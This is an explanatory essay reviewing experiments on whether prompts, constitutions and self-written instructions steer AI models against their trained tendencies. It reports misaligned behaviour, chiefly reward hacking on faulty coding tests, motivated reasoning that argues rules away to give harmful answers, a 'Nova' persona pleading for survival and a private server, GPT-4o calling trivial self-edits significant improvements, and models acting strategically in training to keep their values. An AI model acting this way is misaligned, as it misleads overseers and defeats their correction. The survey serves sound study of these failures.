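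Rakshit and colleagues compared GPT-4o's reasoning with its replies to find out where values were lost. The model often considered achievement, power and stimulation in its reasoning but left them out of its advice, whereas security and universalism (concern for everyone's welfare) more often appeared in its replies. The researchers suggest that pretraining teaches a model to recognise all these values, and later training favours safe, socially acceptable advice. They didn't test this, but it would explain why having other models correct the final reply closed more of the gap than having them correct the reasoning.

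The score also penalises replies for leaving out a value, even if they don't contradict anything. All three mismatches in the business example are omissions of this kind. Good advice is often selective, and reasoning might help a model focus on the few considerations that matter most to the person asking. That would lower its score even if the advice improved.

### Giving a model its own ranking

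Rakshit and colleagues gave the models definitions of the ten values, but didn't show them their own ratings before they replied. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, tried something close to this with 24 models and 16 values, such as truthfulness, privacy, justice and creativity. The values come from versions of Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec.

The models first chose between pairs of values in the abstract, which gave each model a stated ranking. They then decided what to do in 3,000 dilemmas. Each decision counted as a win for some values and a loss for others, and the researchers used these results to produce a second ranking with Elo ratings, the system used in chess. The researchers measured agreement as the correlation between the two rankings, which is negative if one tends to reverse the other.

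The researchers then put each model's stated ranking in its prompt and repeated the dilemmas. If models followed their stated values whenever the prompt included them, the correlation should have risen. It rose modestly in a few small models but fell in many others, including all the Claude models.

The models may have found a long ranking hard to apply, so this result doesn't necessarily mean that their trained preferences overrode the stated ones. Sixteen values form 120 pairs, and a ranking doesn't specify how much truthfulness to give up for a given gain in privacy. A dilemma may also have several values on each side. Mahajan and colleagues cite earlier work by Liu and others in which a similar prompt improved agreement by about 23 per cent with three values but only about 4 per cent with six.

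The size of the gap also depends heavily on how researchers ask. In one version of the test, the models had to choose a side every time. In another, they could also answer "equal preference" or "depends", and the researchers left those answers out of the rankings.

| Options when stating values | Options in the dilemmas | Agreement between the rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Must choose | Must choose | Varies widely between models |
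| May stay neutral | Must choose | Higher, for example up from about 0.2 to about 0.7 in Llama 3.1 405B |
| May stay neutral | May stay neutral | Near zero or negative in many models |

Agreement rose in the second version because the models could decline to rank two values when they had no clear preference, and the remaining comparisons predicted their decisions better. When they could stay neutral in the dilemmas too, many did so most of the time, leaving too few decisions for a meaningful ranking. Their low scores therefore don't show that they acted against their values, since they may often not have had a fixed order of values.

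An earlier test shows how question design can create a gap between the principles models state and the choices they make. Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, asked models 23 general questions, then gave them specific cases with only two possible answers. On a scale from 0 to 1, the share of answers favouring a given principle shifted by an average of 0.37 for GPT-4.1 and 0.36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. One question asked whether language models should avoid gender stereotypes about jobs, and the matching case required the model to complete a sentence about a nurse with "she" or "he". "They" would be the natural way to avoid the stereotype, but it wasn't an option. Another question asked whether people care more about looks than money when choosing a partner, and the model then had to play a man choosing between two women. Someone can believe that most people put looks first without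 doing so themselves.

### When training comes before the rules

The models in these tests weren't told to follow a particular rule, and their training may not have opposed the values they stated. In *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, Howe and Carroll (2025) created a direct conflict by using reinforcement learning to give a small model a preference, then telling it to act on the opposite one.

One of their tasks offers a choice between a reward now and a larger reward later, as when someone can have £100 today or £130 in a year. The experiment had three stages:

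1. The model, Llama 3 8B, reasoned about each of roughly 240 choices and recommended an option. It wrote 16 answers to each question, and a program gave 1 point to those that recommended the reward now and 0 to the rest.
2. Howe and Carroll trained the model towards the highest-scoring answer to each question and away from the lowest-scoring one. They did this for ten rounds, with new answers each time.
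3. They tested the model on about 60 new choices as the training progressed. This time, the prompt contained a constitution telling it to prefer the larger reward later.

The more training the model had received, the less often it obeyed the constitution. The same thing happened when a model was trained to prefer waiting and given a constitution that favoured immediate rewards. Training models to prefer safe options under a constitution that favoured risk, or the reverse, had similar results. So a general preference for caution or quick rewards from before the experiment doesn't explain the models' behaviour. In a fifth task, training rewarded compliance with harmful requests, and the model learned to disregard a constitution that emphasised safety.

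The models seldom rejected their constitutions openly. Instead, they used motivated reasoning, starting with a preferred conclusion and looking for support. One constitution asked for the option with the greatest long-term benefit, but the model recommended the immediate reward, remarking, "I may not even need it in a year". Another model justified writing a racist essay by saying it would make people angry, raise awareness and so help to combat racism.

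Howe and Carroll had a larger model rate the reasoning from 1 (fully genuine) to 5 (fully motivated). Motivated reasoning became more common as obedience fell. To check the ratings, one of the researchers scored 50 examples by hand. The two scores matched in 27 cases and were within one point of each other in 46.

The prompt may have encouraged this reasoning, because it asked for the model's own view before taking it through the constitution. When Howe and Carroll told models to follow the constitution rigorously, they followed it more often on average, but in most of the tasks they still followed it less as training continued. The researchers ran each experiment only once, on a single small model, so the exact course of the decline may not be reliable. They also doubt that a developer would train a model entirely on examples that contradict its constitution.

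Herd worried that a model might reason its way from the goals its developers intended to some other interpretation. These models did reinterpret a stated goal, the constitution, when it conflicted with a built-in one, their trained preference for a reward now. The new interpretation let them keep acting on that preference.

### Training in the rules

The constitution in that experiment was only a few paragraphs in a prompt. Training a model on the constitution's rules should make them harder to remove. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026) tested whether rules learned this way would withstand training that rewarded breaking them.

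The experiment used gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model with about 20 billion weights that anyone can download. The model's constitution had five rules: never game an evaluation, be honest, avoid harm, favour America, and prefer six listed cheeses to six others. The original model had neither of the last two preferences, so it was easy to see whether it learned them.

Khursheed and colleagues first trained the model on thousands of documents describing an assistant that followed the rules. Next, they had the original model answer questions with the constitution in its prompt, then trained on those answers with the constitution removed from the prompt. Finally, they used reinforcement learning to reward answers that followed the rules. The resulting models almost always chose the listed cheeses and American companies without a reminder.

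Next, for the opposing training, the researchers had another model reword requests for help with serious wrongdoing as mathematical problems. They rewarded the model being trained for answering the reworded requests and penalised it for answering the same requests in plain language. The table shows the share of new reworded requests to which the models gave a seriously harmful answer.

| Model | Before opposing training | After 60 steps | After 120 steps |
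|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 8% | 82% | 92% |
| Rules trained in | Less than 8% | 60% | 85–91% |
| Rules trained in, and still rewarded on other requests | Less than 8% | 16–32% | 57–73% |

Training in the rules slowed the change, but after 120 steps it made little difference. The training helped more if the researchers kept rewarding the models for following their constitution on other requests, but most of the reworded requests still eventually got a harmful answer. The models rarely gave harmful answers to requests in plain language, so they had learned a specific exception rather than a general willingness to cause harm.

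Even the delay may not have come from the rule against harm. Another model, trained on a constitution without that rule, gave harmful answers to 59 per cent of the reworded requests after 60 steps. The models with the rule averaged between 55 and 64 per cent, depending on the constitution. Some other effect of the earlier training must have slowed the models down.

The rules had a much clearer effect on the models' reasoning. At the end of the opposing training, 92 per cent of the harmful answers from models with trained-in rules followed an argument that the rules didn't apply. The figure was only 34 per cent for the original model, which often gave no justification at all. Some models claimed that a crime was non-violent, and others treated the request as a purely theoretical exercise. One played down the danger of a weapon, and the paper's title comes from its argument.

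The rule-trained models also called the request harmful or questioned whether to answer it before about 86 per cent of their harmful answers, compared with 24 per cent for the original model. The rule training had taught them to check requests this way, but after the opposing training they answered anyway. The arguments don't seem to have been necessary for this change, since the original model became just as harmful while using them far less.

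Better wording probably wouldn't have prevented it. The constitutions stated that a harmful request is still harmful however someone phrases it. One also required the model to follow its rules without exception, even when faced with a compelling argument, much as Anthropic's constitution does for the few things Claude must never do. Models trained on this text still argued for exceptions.

The constitutions also gave different reasons for the same rules. One gave no reason, another said the rules applied because the constitution assigned them, and a third derived the other rules from loyalty to America. These differences had little effect on how harmful the models became or how often they argued their rules away, although earlier work by Li and others found that explaining the values behind rules makes models less likely to reinterpret them. But loyalty to a country is an unusual reason to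 avoid harm, and a more convincing one might work better. Khursheed and colleagues also trained only one model on each constitution.

Reminding the models of their rules helped a little. After 60 steps of opposing training, the researchers put the constitution back in the prompt, which lowered the rate of harmful answers in all 12 models they tested. They also tried starting the model's reasoning with a promise to check the request against its constitution, and compared this with a neutral promise to restate the problem. In 524 of 3,458 comparisons, or 15 per cent, the model refused after the reminder but answered after the neutral opening. Most of the effect of the opposing training remained with either reminder.

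### When trained values survive

Other researchers have found that trained values can survive further training. Khursheed and colleagues cite work at Anthropic by Kutasov and others, in which the effects of training on a constitution persisted through later reinforcement learning for harmlessness. They also cite Schoen and others, who trained models not to scheme against their developers and found that further training in general abilities weakened the effect only slightly. In a third study, by Jagadeesh and others, models trained towards beneficial traits resisted harmful training better than models given the same amount of other training.

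These findings don't contradict the experiment with reworded requests. Khursheed and colleagues suggest that values persist when later training doesn't reward their opposite, which would explain the first two results. The third result compares models, and in their own experiment the rule-trained models also resisted better than the original for a while.

Some of the rules lasted in their experiment too. The preference for the listed cheeses mostly survived, and the opposing training hardly increased lying in the rule-trained models, though it did in the original model. Another kind of opposing training rewarded models for cheating on programming tasks. On tasks with faulty tests, which a program could pass only by cheating, the original model's rate of cheating rose from 3 to 38 per cent. The rule-trained models also learned to cheat on these tasks. But on short writing tasks, such as a thank-you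 note graded by how often it used words like "grateful", they cheated about half as often as the original. The opposing training weakened the rules most in situations similar to those where it had rewarded breaking them.

Values can also fade when nothing opposes them. The models often became less inclined to favour America whether or not the later training rewarded breaking rules, and even when the researchers kept rewarding them for following the constitution. Khursheed and colleagues cite two other studies with similar results. Korbak and others found that later training in general abilities removed some of the effects of training on documents about good behaviour, and Baines and others found that a small amount of conflicting data could erase those effects.

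The opposing training was deliberately extreme, with half the requests in each step reworded as mathematics. The researchers also trained a relatively small set of added parameters instead of adjusting all the network's weights. A larger model with more thorough training might keep following its rules for longer.

### Keeping to a goal over a long task

Most agents get their goals from a prompt, and developers don't usually train them to do the opposite. But during a long task, an agent also reads a lot of other text, including messages from people who want something else and a growing record of its own actions. Researchers call it goal drift when an agent's behaviour gradually moves away from the goal it was given.

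Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured goal drift in a simulated investment firm. The prompt told an agent either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. Each available share served only one of these goals, so the agent couldn't pursue both with the same money. In each simulated quarter, the agent received news stories and emails from staff and investors that favoured the other goal but never directly told it to pursue that goal.

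The researchers also ran the simulation without this pressure and compared the shares the agent bought. An agent that put 80 per cent of its budget into the right shares without pressure and 60 per cent under pressure had a drift score of 0.2. With an ordinary prompt, agents meant to maximise profits drifted by 0.51 to 0.93, and those meant to minimise emissions drifted by 0.25 to 0.37. When the researchers used a firmer prompt, telling the agent that it had "one and only" one goal and should ignore the other, the drift nearly disappeared.

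Models drifted more from profits toward cutting emissions than in the other direction. They might have preferred to protect the environment, or the messages for that side might have been more persuasive. An email explaining how the agent could help pension funds by changing its investments worked better than a blunt demand, probably because developers train models to be helpful.

Arike and colleagues made the task harder by asking the agent to pursue profits first so that it could reduce emissions later. The agent had to notice when the firm had grown large enough, then switch to reducing emissions and sell its polluting shares. In 240 runs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong shares after the switch, even when the profit phase ran to more than 90,000 tokens. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters. Agents were generally worse at selling old shares than at choosing new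 ones, although the prompt told them to do both.

At the end of the hardest version, the researchers asked each agent what its goal was. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never named profit, but GPT-4o mini gave a goal close to it in most runs. GPT-4o mini's stated goal had changed along with its behaviour, and it had come to treat profit, a temporary means, as the goal itself.

To find out why, the researchers replaced the record of the profit phase with a single token repeated to the same length. Most agents then drifted much less, so distance from the original instruction wasn't the main cause. When the researchers instead kept the messages the agent received but replaced its own replies with random strings, drift increased with the number of strings. This suggests that agents were continuing the pattern of their earlier replies, though most of the correlations supporting this explanation weren't statistically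 significant.

### Taking over another agent's drift

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the test with newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. The agents had to maximise profits for 30 quarters under pressure to reduce emissions. Apart from small fluctuations, none of the newer models drifted, while GPT-4o mini, included for comparison, still drifted.

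The newer models then received the record of a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted, and had to continue it for ten more quarters. The goal in the prompt was still to maximise profits. The versions of Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash that don't reason before acting continued the drift and generally made it worse. Reasoning models resisted it better, but those from Google and Anthropic often recognised the right goal but didn't fully pursue it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to maximising profits.

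The result was similar when the agent had to pursue an emissions goal temporarily before returning to profits. When a newer model took over from a GPT-4o mini agent that hadn't switched back properly, the newer model usually identified the right goal and spent new money on the right shares, but kept the wrong shares it had inherited. After the longest temporary phase, only GPT-5.1 consistently corrected this within ten quarters.

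Agents can also be misled by the record of their past actions. In another test, Menon and colleagues let an agent maximise profits for 15 quarters, then edited the original instruction in its prompt to make the goal minimising emissions, without announcing the change in a new message. Qwen3-235B and the non-reasoning version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept maximising profits. The reasoning version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the GPT and Gemini models usually switched to the new goal.

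Following the developer's instructions at the start evidently doesn't guarantee that a model will detect when it has stopped following them. The researchers put one goal in the developer's standing instructions and the opposite goal in a message from the user, with no other pressure. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini followed the standing instructions every time. Qwen3-235B did next best, yet it had readily adopted another agent's drift. Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning and the Gemini models mostly followed the user, although they had resisted drift better than Qwen3-235B in some of the other tests.

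Menon and colleagues also tried a simulated emergency department, where the prompt told agents to put insured patients first but they faced pressure to treat the sickest. They report that the effect of another agent's record depended heavily on the setting, so the figures from the investment task may not apply elsewhere.

In a sense, training prevails in these cases too. Pretraining rewards a model for continuing a text as it has begun, and an agent does this when it copies a record of drift. It would copy a record of the opposite behaviour just as readily, so it isn't pursuing emissions as a goal of its own.

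### What favours the prompt and what favours training

The experiments suggest four conditions that affect whether a model follows its prompt or tendencies from its training.

| | Favours the prompt | Favours training |
|---|---|---|
| What training rewarded | Nothing that conflicts with the instruction | Breaking the instruction in similar situations |
| The instruction | One explicit goal that says what to ignore | A long list of values to weigh in each case |
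| The text so far | Actions that fit the instruction | A long record of actions that don't |
| Reasoning before acting | The model has lost track of a clear goal | The model has a trained preference to justify |

The first condition seems to matter most. Prompts worked well in the investment task, where nobody had trained the agents to favour emissions over profits. They worked badly after Howe and Carroll's ten rounds of opposing training, and not much better when Khursheed and colleagues had trained in the same rules beforehand. But those experiments used much smaller models than the investment task, so model size could explain part of the difference. A fairer comparison would be to reward a large model for maximising profits and measure how much of that training it takes before a firm prompt to minimise emissions stops working.

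Reasoning can draw on both the prompt and the trained preference, so its effects vary. It helped Claude Sonnet 4.5 detect that its instructions had changed, but Llama 3 8B used it to justify not following its instructions.

The office assistant learned to prefer fast suppliers without being rewarded for disobeying a manager, so a firm instruction to buy from the cheapest supplier would have a good chance of working. A long file of past orders from supplier A might weaken the instruction's effect. If the developers had instead rewarded the assistant for choosing A even when the manager asked for the lowest invoice, it would probably keep ordering from A and come up with a reason why the instruction didn't apply to paper orders.

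## Can a model make a change in its goals last?

Suppose the office assistant concludes on Monday that "save money" must include the wages of staff who wait for paper. On Tuesday, the manager opens a new conversation, and the model starts again from its instructions and weights. Monday's conclusion makes no difference unless a record of it has survived. That record could be in the text of a conversation that is still going on, in a file the program adds to later prompts, or in the weights.

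| Where the conclusion is | How it affects later behaviour | What removes it |
|---|---|---|
| The current conversation | The model takes it in again with each new token it writes | Starting a new conversation, or cutting old text to make room |
| Stored memory, or instructions the model wrote for itself | The model saves it, the program loads it next time, and the model acts on it | Deleting, restoring or rewriting the file |
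| The weights | Someone trains the model on text or scores that reflect it | Further training, or going back to an earlier copy |

Even a conclusion that lasts may have no effect. A saved note is just another part of the prompt, so a tendency from training can override it, as one overrode Howe and Carroll's constitutions.

### Two copies of Claude

The best-measured changes within a conversation come from experiments in which two copies of the same model talk to each other. Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, a report on the company's tests of the model, describes 200 such conversations, each 30 turns long. The copies, which had no task, typically began by asking each other about consciousness, then expressed gratitude, and ended with spiritual phrases and strings of emoji, and one conversation contains the same spiral emoji 2,725 times.

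Anthropic calls this the "spiritual bliss" attractor, a state that conversations keep moving towards, and says it didn't intentionally train the model to behave this way. In Asterisk's *Claude Finds God*, a researcher who set up such experiments recalls that basically all the conversations followed the same path.

These copies had no goal to abandon. Safety tests are more relevant, because in them an automated auditor gave Claude Opus 4 a particular task or role, sometimes a harmful one. The model entered the same state within 50 turns in about 13 per cent of these tests. In one test, the auditor was trying to bring out dangerous reward-seeking. The model planned a hidden network with untraceable payments, then said that they had fulfilled the system's purpose by understanding it, and finished with fragments of Buddhist verse.

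So a long conversation can displace an assigned goal. But the model doesn't seem to have reasoned its way to a new goal, which is what Herd fears. *The Claude Bliss Attractor*, an essay on Astral Codex Ten, first compares the drift to an AI copying a picture again and again, where a slight bias in each copy can add up to a large change. If each reply contained 10 per cent more expressions of gratitude than the one before, the thirtieth would contain about 16 times as many as the first. The investment agents that continued the pattern of their own earlier replies may have drifted similarly.

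The copies probably hadn't discovered a hidden final goal either. When Anthropic let them end the conversation at any time, they stopped after about seven turns, according to Nautilus' *Why Are These AI Chatbots Blissing Out*. By then they had discussed consciousness and thanked each other, but they hadn't reached the blissful stage. Wanting that state above all would have given them a reason to stay, though they may not have foreseen that the conversation was heading there.

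Later Claude models also drift towards other subjects. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's tests, lists consciousness as the most common topic for Claude Opus 4, in about 35 per cent of conversations. The most common topic for Claude Opus 4.6 was performativity, in about 46 per cent, and for Claude Haiku 4.5 it was the conversation itself.

The blissful state ends with the conversation, but the tendency to enter it comes from the weights. A new pair of copies is therefore likely to drift the same way, with no memory of earlier copies doing so.

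### The Nova personas

In other well-known cases, from early 2025, users reported that ChatGPT, mostly when running GPT-4o, had told them it was a conscious being that wanted to survive. It often called itself Nova. Zvi's blog post *Going Nova* (2025) reprints an account by Tyler Alterman, whose relative "Bob" had spent a week talking to Nova.

Nova called Bob its protector, asked him to introduce it to Alterman, and prepared talking points for the call. It said it existed only in a single chat thread and would be erased if the thread was lost, and suggested moving to a private server. When Alterman told the program to stop role-playing, it explained in ChatGPT's usual manner that it had generated the character in response to what Bob seemed to want. When Bob became upset, Nova returned and insisted that it was sentient. Alterman finally convinced Bob that Nova was only a character by having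 the program play several others, including a dim one called Robert.

This is an anecdote, and one commenter on Zvi's post thought parts of it might be embellished. Another asked what evidence there was that such cases were common. In mid-March 2025, a LessWrong moderator reported 10 to 20 submissions a day inspired by Nova or similar experiences. Many people had evidently had them, but the figure doesn't show what share of conversations went this way.

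The shared name may have an ordinary explanation. A commenter who asked various models to name themselves found that GPT-4o usually chose Nova, which is also the name of one of OpenAI's synthetic voices.

Did the model's goal change, or was it playing a role? While the role lasted, Nova's new stated goal of survival shaped what the model wrote, including its plans for the call. But both the role and the goal came and went within minutes, depending on what Bob and Alterman said.

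The same weights produced Nova, Robert and the usual assistant, so the goal of survival didn't depend on any change to the weights. One commenter argued that Alterman's demonstration proved little, because his instructions might have just replaced a character who claimed to be conscious with one who denied it. That objection is reasonable if the question is whether Nova was conscious, but it doesn't undermine the conclusion about the goal.

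Nova was therefore roughly right that losing the thread would end it, unless ChatGPT's memory feature had saved something about Nova that could bring the character back in a new conversation. Another commenter suspected that this feature was why nearly all such reports involved ChatGPT. Nobody in the discussion tested this, for instance by comparing users with the feature on to those with it off.

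### Models that write their own instructions

Stroganov (2026), in *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, gave models a direct way to make changes last. Six models could write the system prompt, or standing instructions, that their next version would receive. Each run began with an empty prompt and repeated the following steps:

1. The model read its current instructions and any message that the previous version had left for it.
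2. It drafted new instructions.
3. It started conversations with a copy of itself that was using the draft, and wrote an evaluation of the results.
4. It adopted the draft, rejected it and tried again, or declared that no further change would help.

If the model adopted a draft, the program loaded it as the instructions for the next round. Most runs could last up to 20 rounds.

Stroganov used three kinds of assignment, or modes. In freedom mode, the model had no goal and could do what it liked with the tools, including nothing. In happiness mode, it had to create a happier version of itself, and in improvement mode, a better one. In both of these modes, it decided for itself what "happier" or "better" meant. Each of the six models went through each mode three times, for a total of 54 runs. The table shows the version at which the model declared itself finished, or a dash if it never did.

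| Model | Freedom | Happiness | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1, 1, 3 | 2, 3, 10 | 1, 2, 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1, 2, 7 | 3, 4, 6 | 1, 1, 2 |
| Grok-4 | 6, 10, 10 | 6, 6, 20 | –, –, – |
| GPT-5.1 | 3, 4, 5 | –, –, – | 11, –, – |
| Gemini-3 Pro | 4, 15, – | –, –, – | –, –, – |
| GPT-4o | 2, –, – | –, –, – | –, –, – |

Stroganov concludes that whether a run stops depends more on the model than on the mode. The Claude models, which always stopped, and GPT-4o, which stopped in only one of nine runs, clearly fit this conclusion. Stroganov let one of GPT-4o's improvement runs continue to version 101 without it finishing. But the mode made a large difference for Grok-4 and GPT-5.1. Overall, the models stopped in 15 of the 18 freedom runs, 9 of the happiness runs and 7 of the improvement runs. Perhaps models can finish describing themselves more easily than they can run out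 of improvements to make.

The Claude models also rejected their own drafts much more often. Claude Opus 4.5 rejected about 72 per cent, and in several runs asked whether it was improving things or "rearranging deck chairs". GPT-4o rejected under 4 per cent. Between versions 49 and 50 of its longest run, it mainly swapped adjectives and section labels, such as "Enhanced" for "Unbounded", and described the result as a significant improvement. Grok-4 once added only the words "health literacy" and called this "a genuine step forward".

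Herd suggested that a model with a memory might use it to make its goals permanent. The Claude models did settle on a set of instructions, but they stopped revising them because they found no evidence that another change would help, and they didn't say they were trying to constrain their successors.

Gemini-3 Pro's happiness runs show that saved instructions may not make a change last. In one run, the model became "the Weaver", who enjoyed tying ideas together. The next version decided that a tapestry is dead because it doesn't grow, and became "the Gardener". A later version found gardening too much of a responsibility. The Gardener or a similar character appeared at versions 5, 11, 15 and 20, and the Weaver at 10, 14 and 19. Each version received the previous identity in writing but could replace it.

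The happiness runs also produced the clearest changes in stated purpose. In 8 of the 18 runs, the final instructions described only the model's own state and no longer described a user to help. In one run, GPT-4o had stopped calling itself an AI by version 10. But the models' assignment was to increase their own happiness rather than the user's, so these changes are better evidence that they followed an instruction than that they reached a conclusion of their own.

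### Did the stated values stay the same?

Stroganov used a language model to classify the values in the first and last instructions of every run and find out which ones the models shared. Clarity, curiosity and honesty each appeared in at least five of every model's nine runs, usually from the first version. Helpfulness just missed this standard, appearing in only four of GPT-4o's runs. A search of all 134 sets of instructions from freedom mode found no words about domination, deception or seeking power.

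These three values were common to all the models, but individual runs were less consistent. A separate keyword count tracked honesty, helpfulness, safety and uncertainty from version to version. In 22 of the 54 runs, the model dropped at least one of these after including it earlier. Some of these drops happened because the model shortened the text. Claude Sonnet 4.5 cut one set of instructions from 269 words to eight: "Truth over performance. Curiosity as pleasure. Thinking together." The shorter version no longer mentioned helpfulness or uncertainty, although someone could read "Thinking together" as a kind of help.

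The shared values probably came from the models' training rather than from working on the instructions. Stroganov asked five of the models about their values outside the experiment. Each model's final instructions resembled its own answers more closely than any other model's answers.

Stroganov stresses that these findings describe the wording of the prompts, not the models' behavior. A model could become less honest even while keeping the word "honesty" in its prompt through a hundred versions, or stay honest after dropping it. The study didn't use any standard test to compare how models behaved under their first and last instructions.

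It did include a blind comparison of successive versions from the improvement runs. For each pair of versions, the model answered one of its own test questions again, once with the old instructions and once with the new. The same model, using the old instructions, then judged which answer was better. It judged each pair of answers twice, in both orders, and Stroganov counted a preference only if the two judgements agreed. Gemini-3 Pro was no longer available.

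| Model | Comparisons | New version better | Old version better | No reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Grok-4 | 20 | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| GPT-5.1 | 18 | 3 | 8 | 7 |
| GPT-4o | 20 | 0 | 0 | 20 |

GPT-4o described its changes confidently, but they made no reliable difference in any of the 20 comparisons, which ranged from its first version to its 96th. GPT-5.1's changes more often made its answers worse, apparently because they became longer and less concrete. Most of the Claude models' gains came from replacing the empty prompt with their first instructions. Across all five models, first instructions beat an empty prompt in only 9 of 16 comparisons.

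The comparison is better evidence about quality than about values, because two answers can be equally good but favour different values, and about 78 per cent of GPT-4o's test questions were routine requests that seldom bring values into conflict. It also covered only neighbouring versions. Changes too small to detect at each step could add up, so GPT-4o's first and last instructions might lead to noticeably different answers.

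The exact stopping rates are also uncertain, because there were only three runs of each kind. Companies may add hidden instructions, which could explain some of the differences between models. Stroganov discloses that Claude, which does well in the study, helped write the paper.

### Coding agents that edit their values

Another experiment tested whether agents that could rewrite their values performed differently. Liang, Waldner and Miikkulainen (2026), in *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build*, gave agents running Claude Opus 5 a programming problem and 15 sessions to improve their solution. The agents kept only what they had saved in their files between sessions. One file contained a short statement of values based on Schwartz's theory, the source of the ten values in the VALDI test. For example, agents assigned openness were told to prefer bold changes to safe adjustments,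 and those assigned conservation received the opposite kind of guidance.

In the main experiments, the program restored the original statement before every session, so agents' edits to it did not carry over. On six kinds of task combined, agents assigned openness did better than agents told they had no values, and agents assigned conservation did worse.

Liang and colleagues also ran a version of one task, drawing a polygon that met certain constraints, in which agents could edit their values and keep the edits. They did ten runs for each starting statement. One of these statements was irrelevant text of similar length.

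| Starting statement | Average score with fixed values | Average score with editable values |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | 571,927 | 557,242 |
| Transcendence (concern for others) | 559,474 | 548,128 |
| No values | 550,220 | 552,375 |
| Irrelevant text | 549,616 | 542,313 |
| Enhancement (achievement and power) | 546,739 | 540,794 |
| Conservation | 511,544 | 536,851 |

The gap between the highest and lowest averages shrank to about a third of its original size, from 60,383 to 20,391. Only the fall for openness and the rise for conservation were statistically significant. Openness still had the highest average and conservation the lowest, so the starting statements may still have had some influence.

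Agents assigned openness and agents assigned conservation both scored closer over time to agents given no values, as we would expect if they had gradually replaced the assigned values with the model's ordinary way of working. But the edited statements also grew to several times their original length, and most became highly specific to the polygon problem. The agents may have kept their values but added so much practical advice that the values mattered less.

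The scores can't distinguish these explanations. That would require checking whether the edited statements still favoured bold or cautious changes, and whether the agents' later code followed those statements. Liang and colleagues also didn't test whether the edited statements affected work on other tasks.

### Training on a model's own text

A conclusion stored in a model's weights would affect its behaviour without anyone loading a file. A reader of Zvi's post suggested that if models could update their weights during use, states like Nova would become locked in and users could no longer switch them off. To get a conclusion into an ordinary model's weights, someone has to collect the model's text and retrain the model on it.

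The size of this effect depends on which text the developers choose. Suppose that in 30 of 1,000 conversations, the office assistant concludes that "save money" includes the cost of waiting. If the developers train it on all 1,000, 3 per cent of the examples contain that conclusion. If they train it only on the 100 in which paper arrived soonest, and 20 of these contain the conclusion, the share rises to 20 per cent. The conclusion would then be more likely to spread to new conversations, even though the developers wanted only quick deliveries and the assistant had no plan to change itself.

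Developers and researchers already train models on text or judgements that models produce. Stroganov cites a 2023 experiment by Huang and others in which models improved at reasoning by learning from their own solutions, but better reasoning isn't a change of values. Anthropic's constitutional training also uses a model's own judgements and does affect its values, but the developers choose the principles.

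Two of the 2026 experiments described earlier also trained models on their own output. Khursheed and colleagues used a model's own answers to help give it a lasting preference for certain cheeses. Blandfort and Pawar trained models on records of the models' own behaviour, which changed how they behaved.

In both experiments, the researchers chose what to train on. To test whether a model's own conclusion could last in its weights, they could start with instructions from Stroganov's freedom runs, which the models wrote without an assigned goal. They would then have each model answer thousands of questions with its final instructions, train it on the answers, and remove the instructions. If the model then behaved differently from the original when values conflicted, and did so as its instructions described, the goals it wrote for itself would have become part of its weights.

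Even then, the model would have depended on the researchers to do the training, much as Pascal's listener depended on habit to give him new goals. A model with access to its own training data might need less help. Researchers at Anthropic and Redwood Research have found that some models behave strategically in training to keep values they already had. That is different from adopting a new value after thinking about it, but it means developers can't assume a model's choices don't affect what training does to it.

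A change in the weights isn't necessarily permanent either. Further training can weaken it, just as opposing training weakened the rules in Khursheed and colleagues' models. Developers who kept an earlier copy of the weights can also restore it, which removes the change completely.
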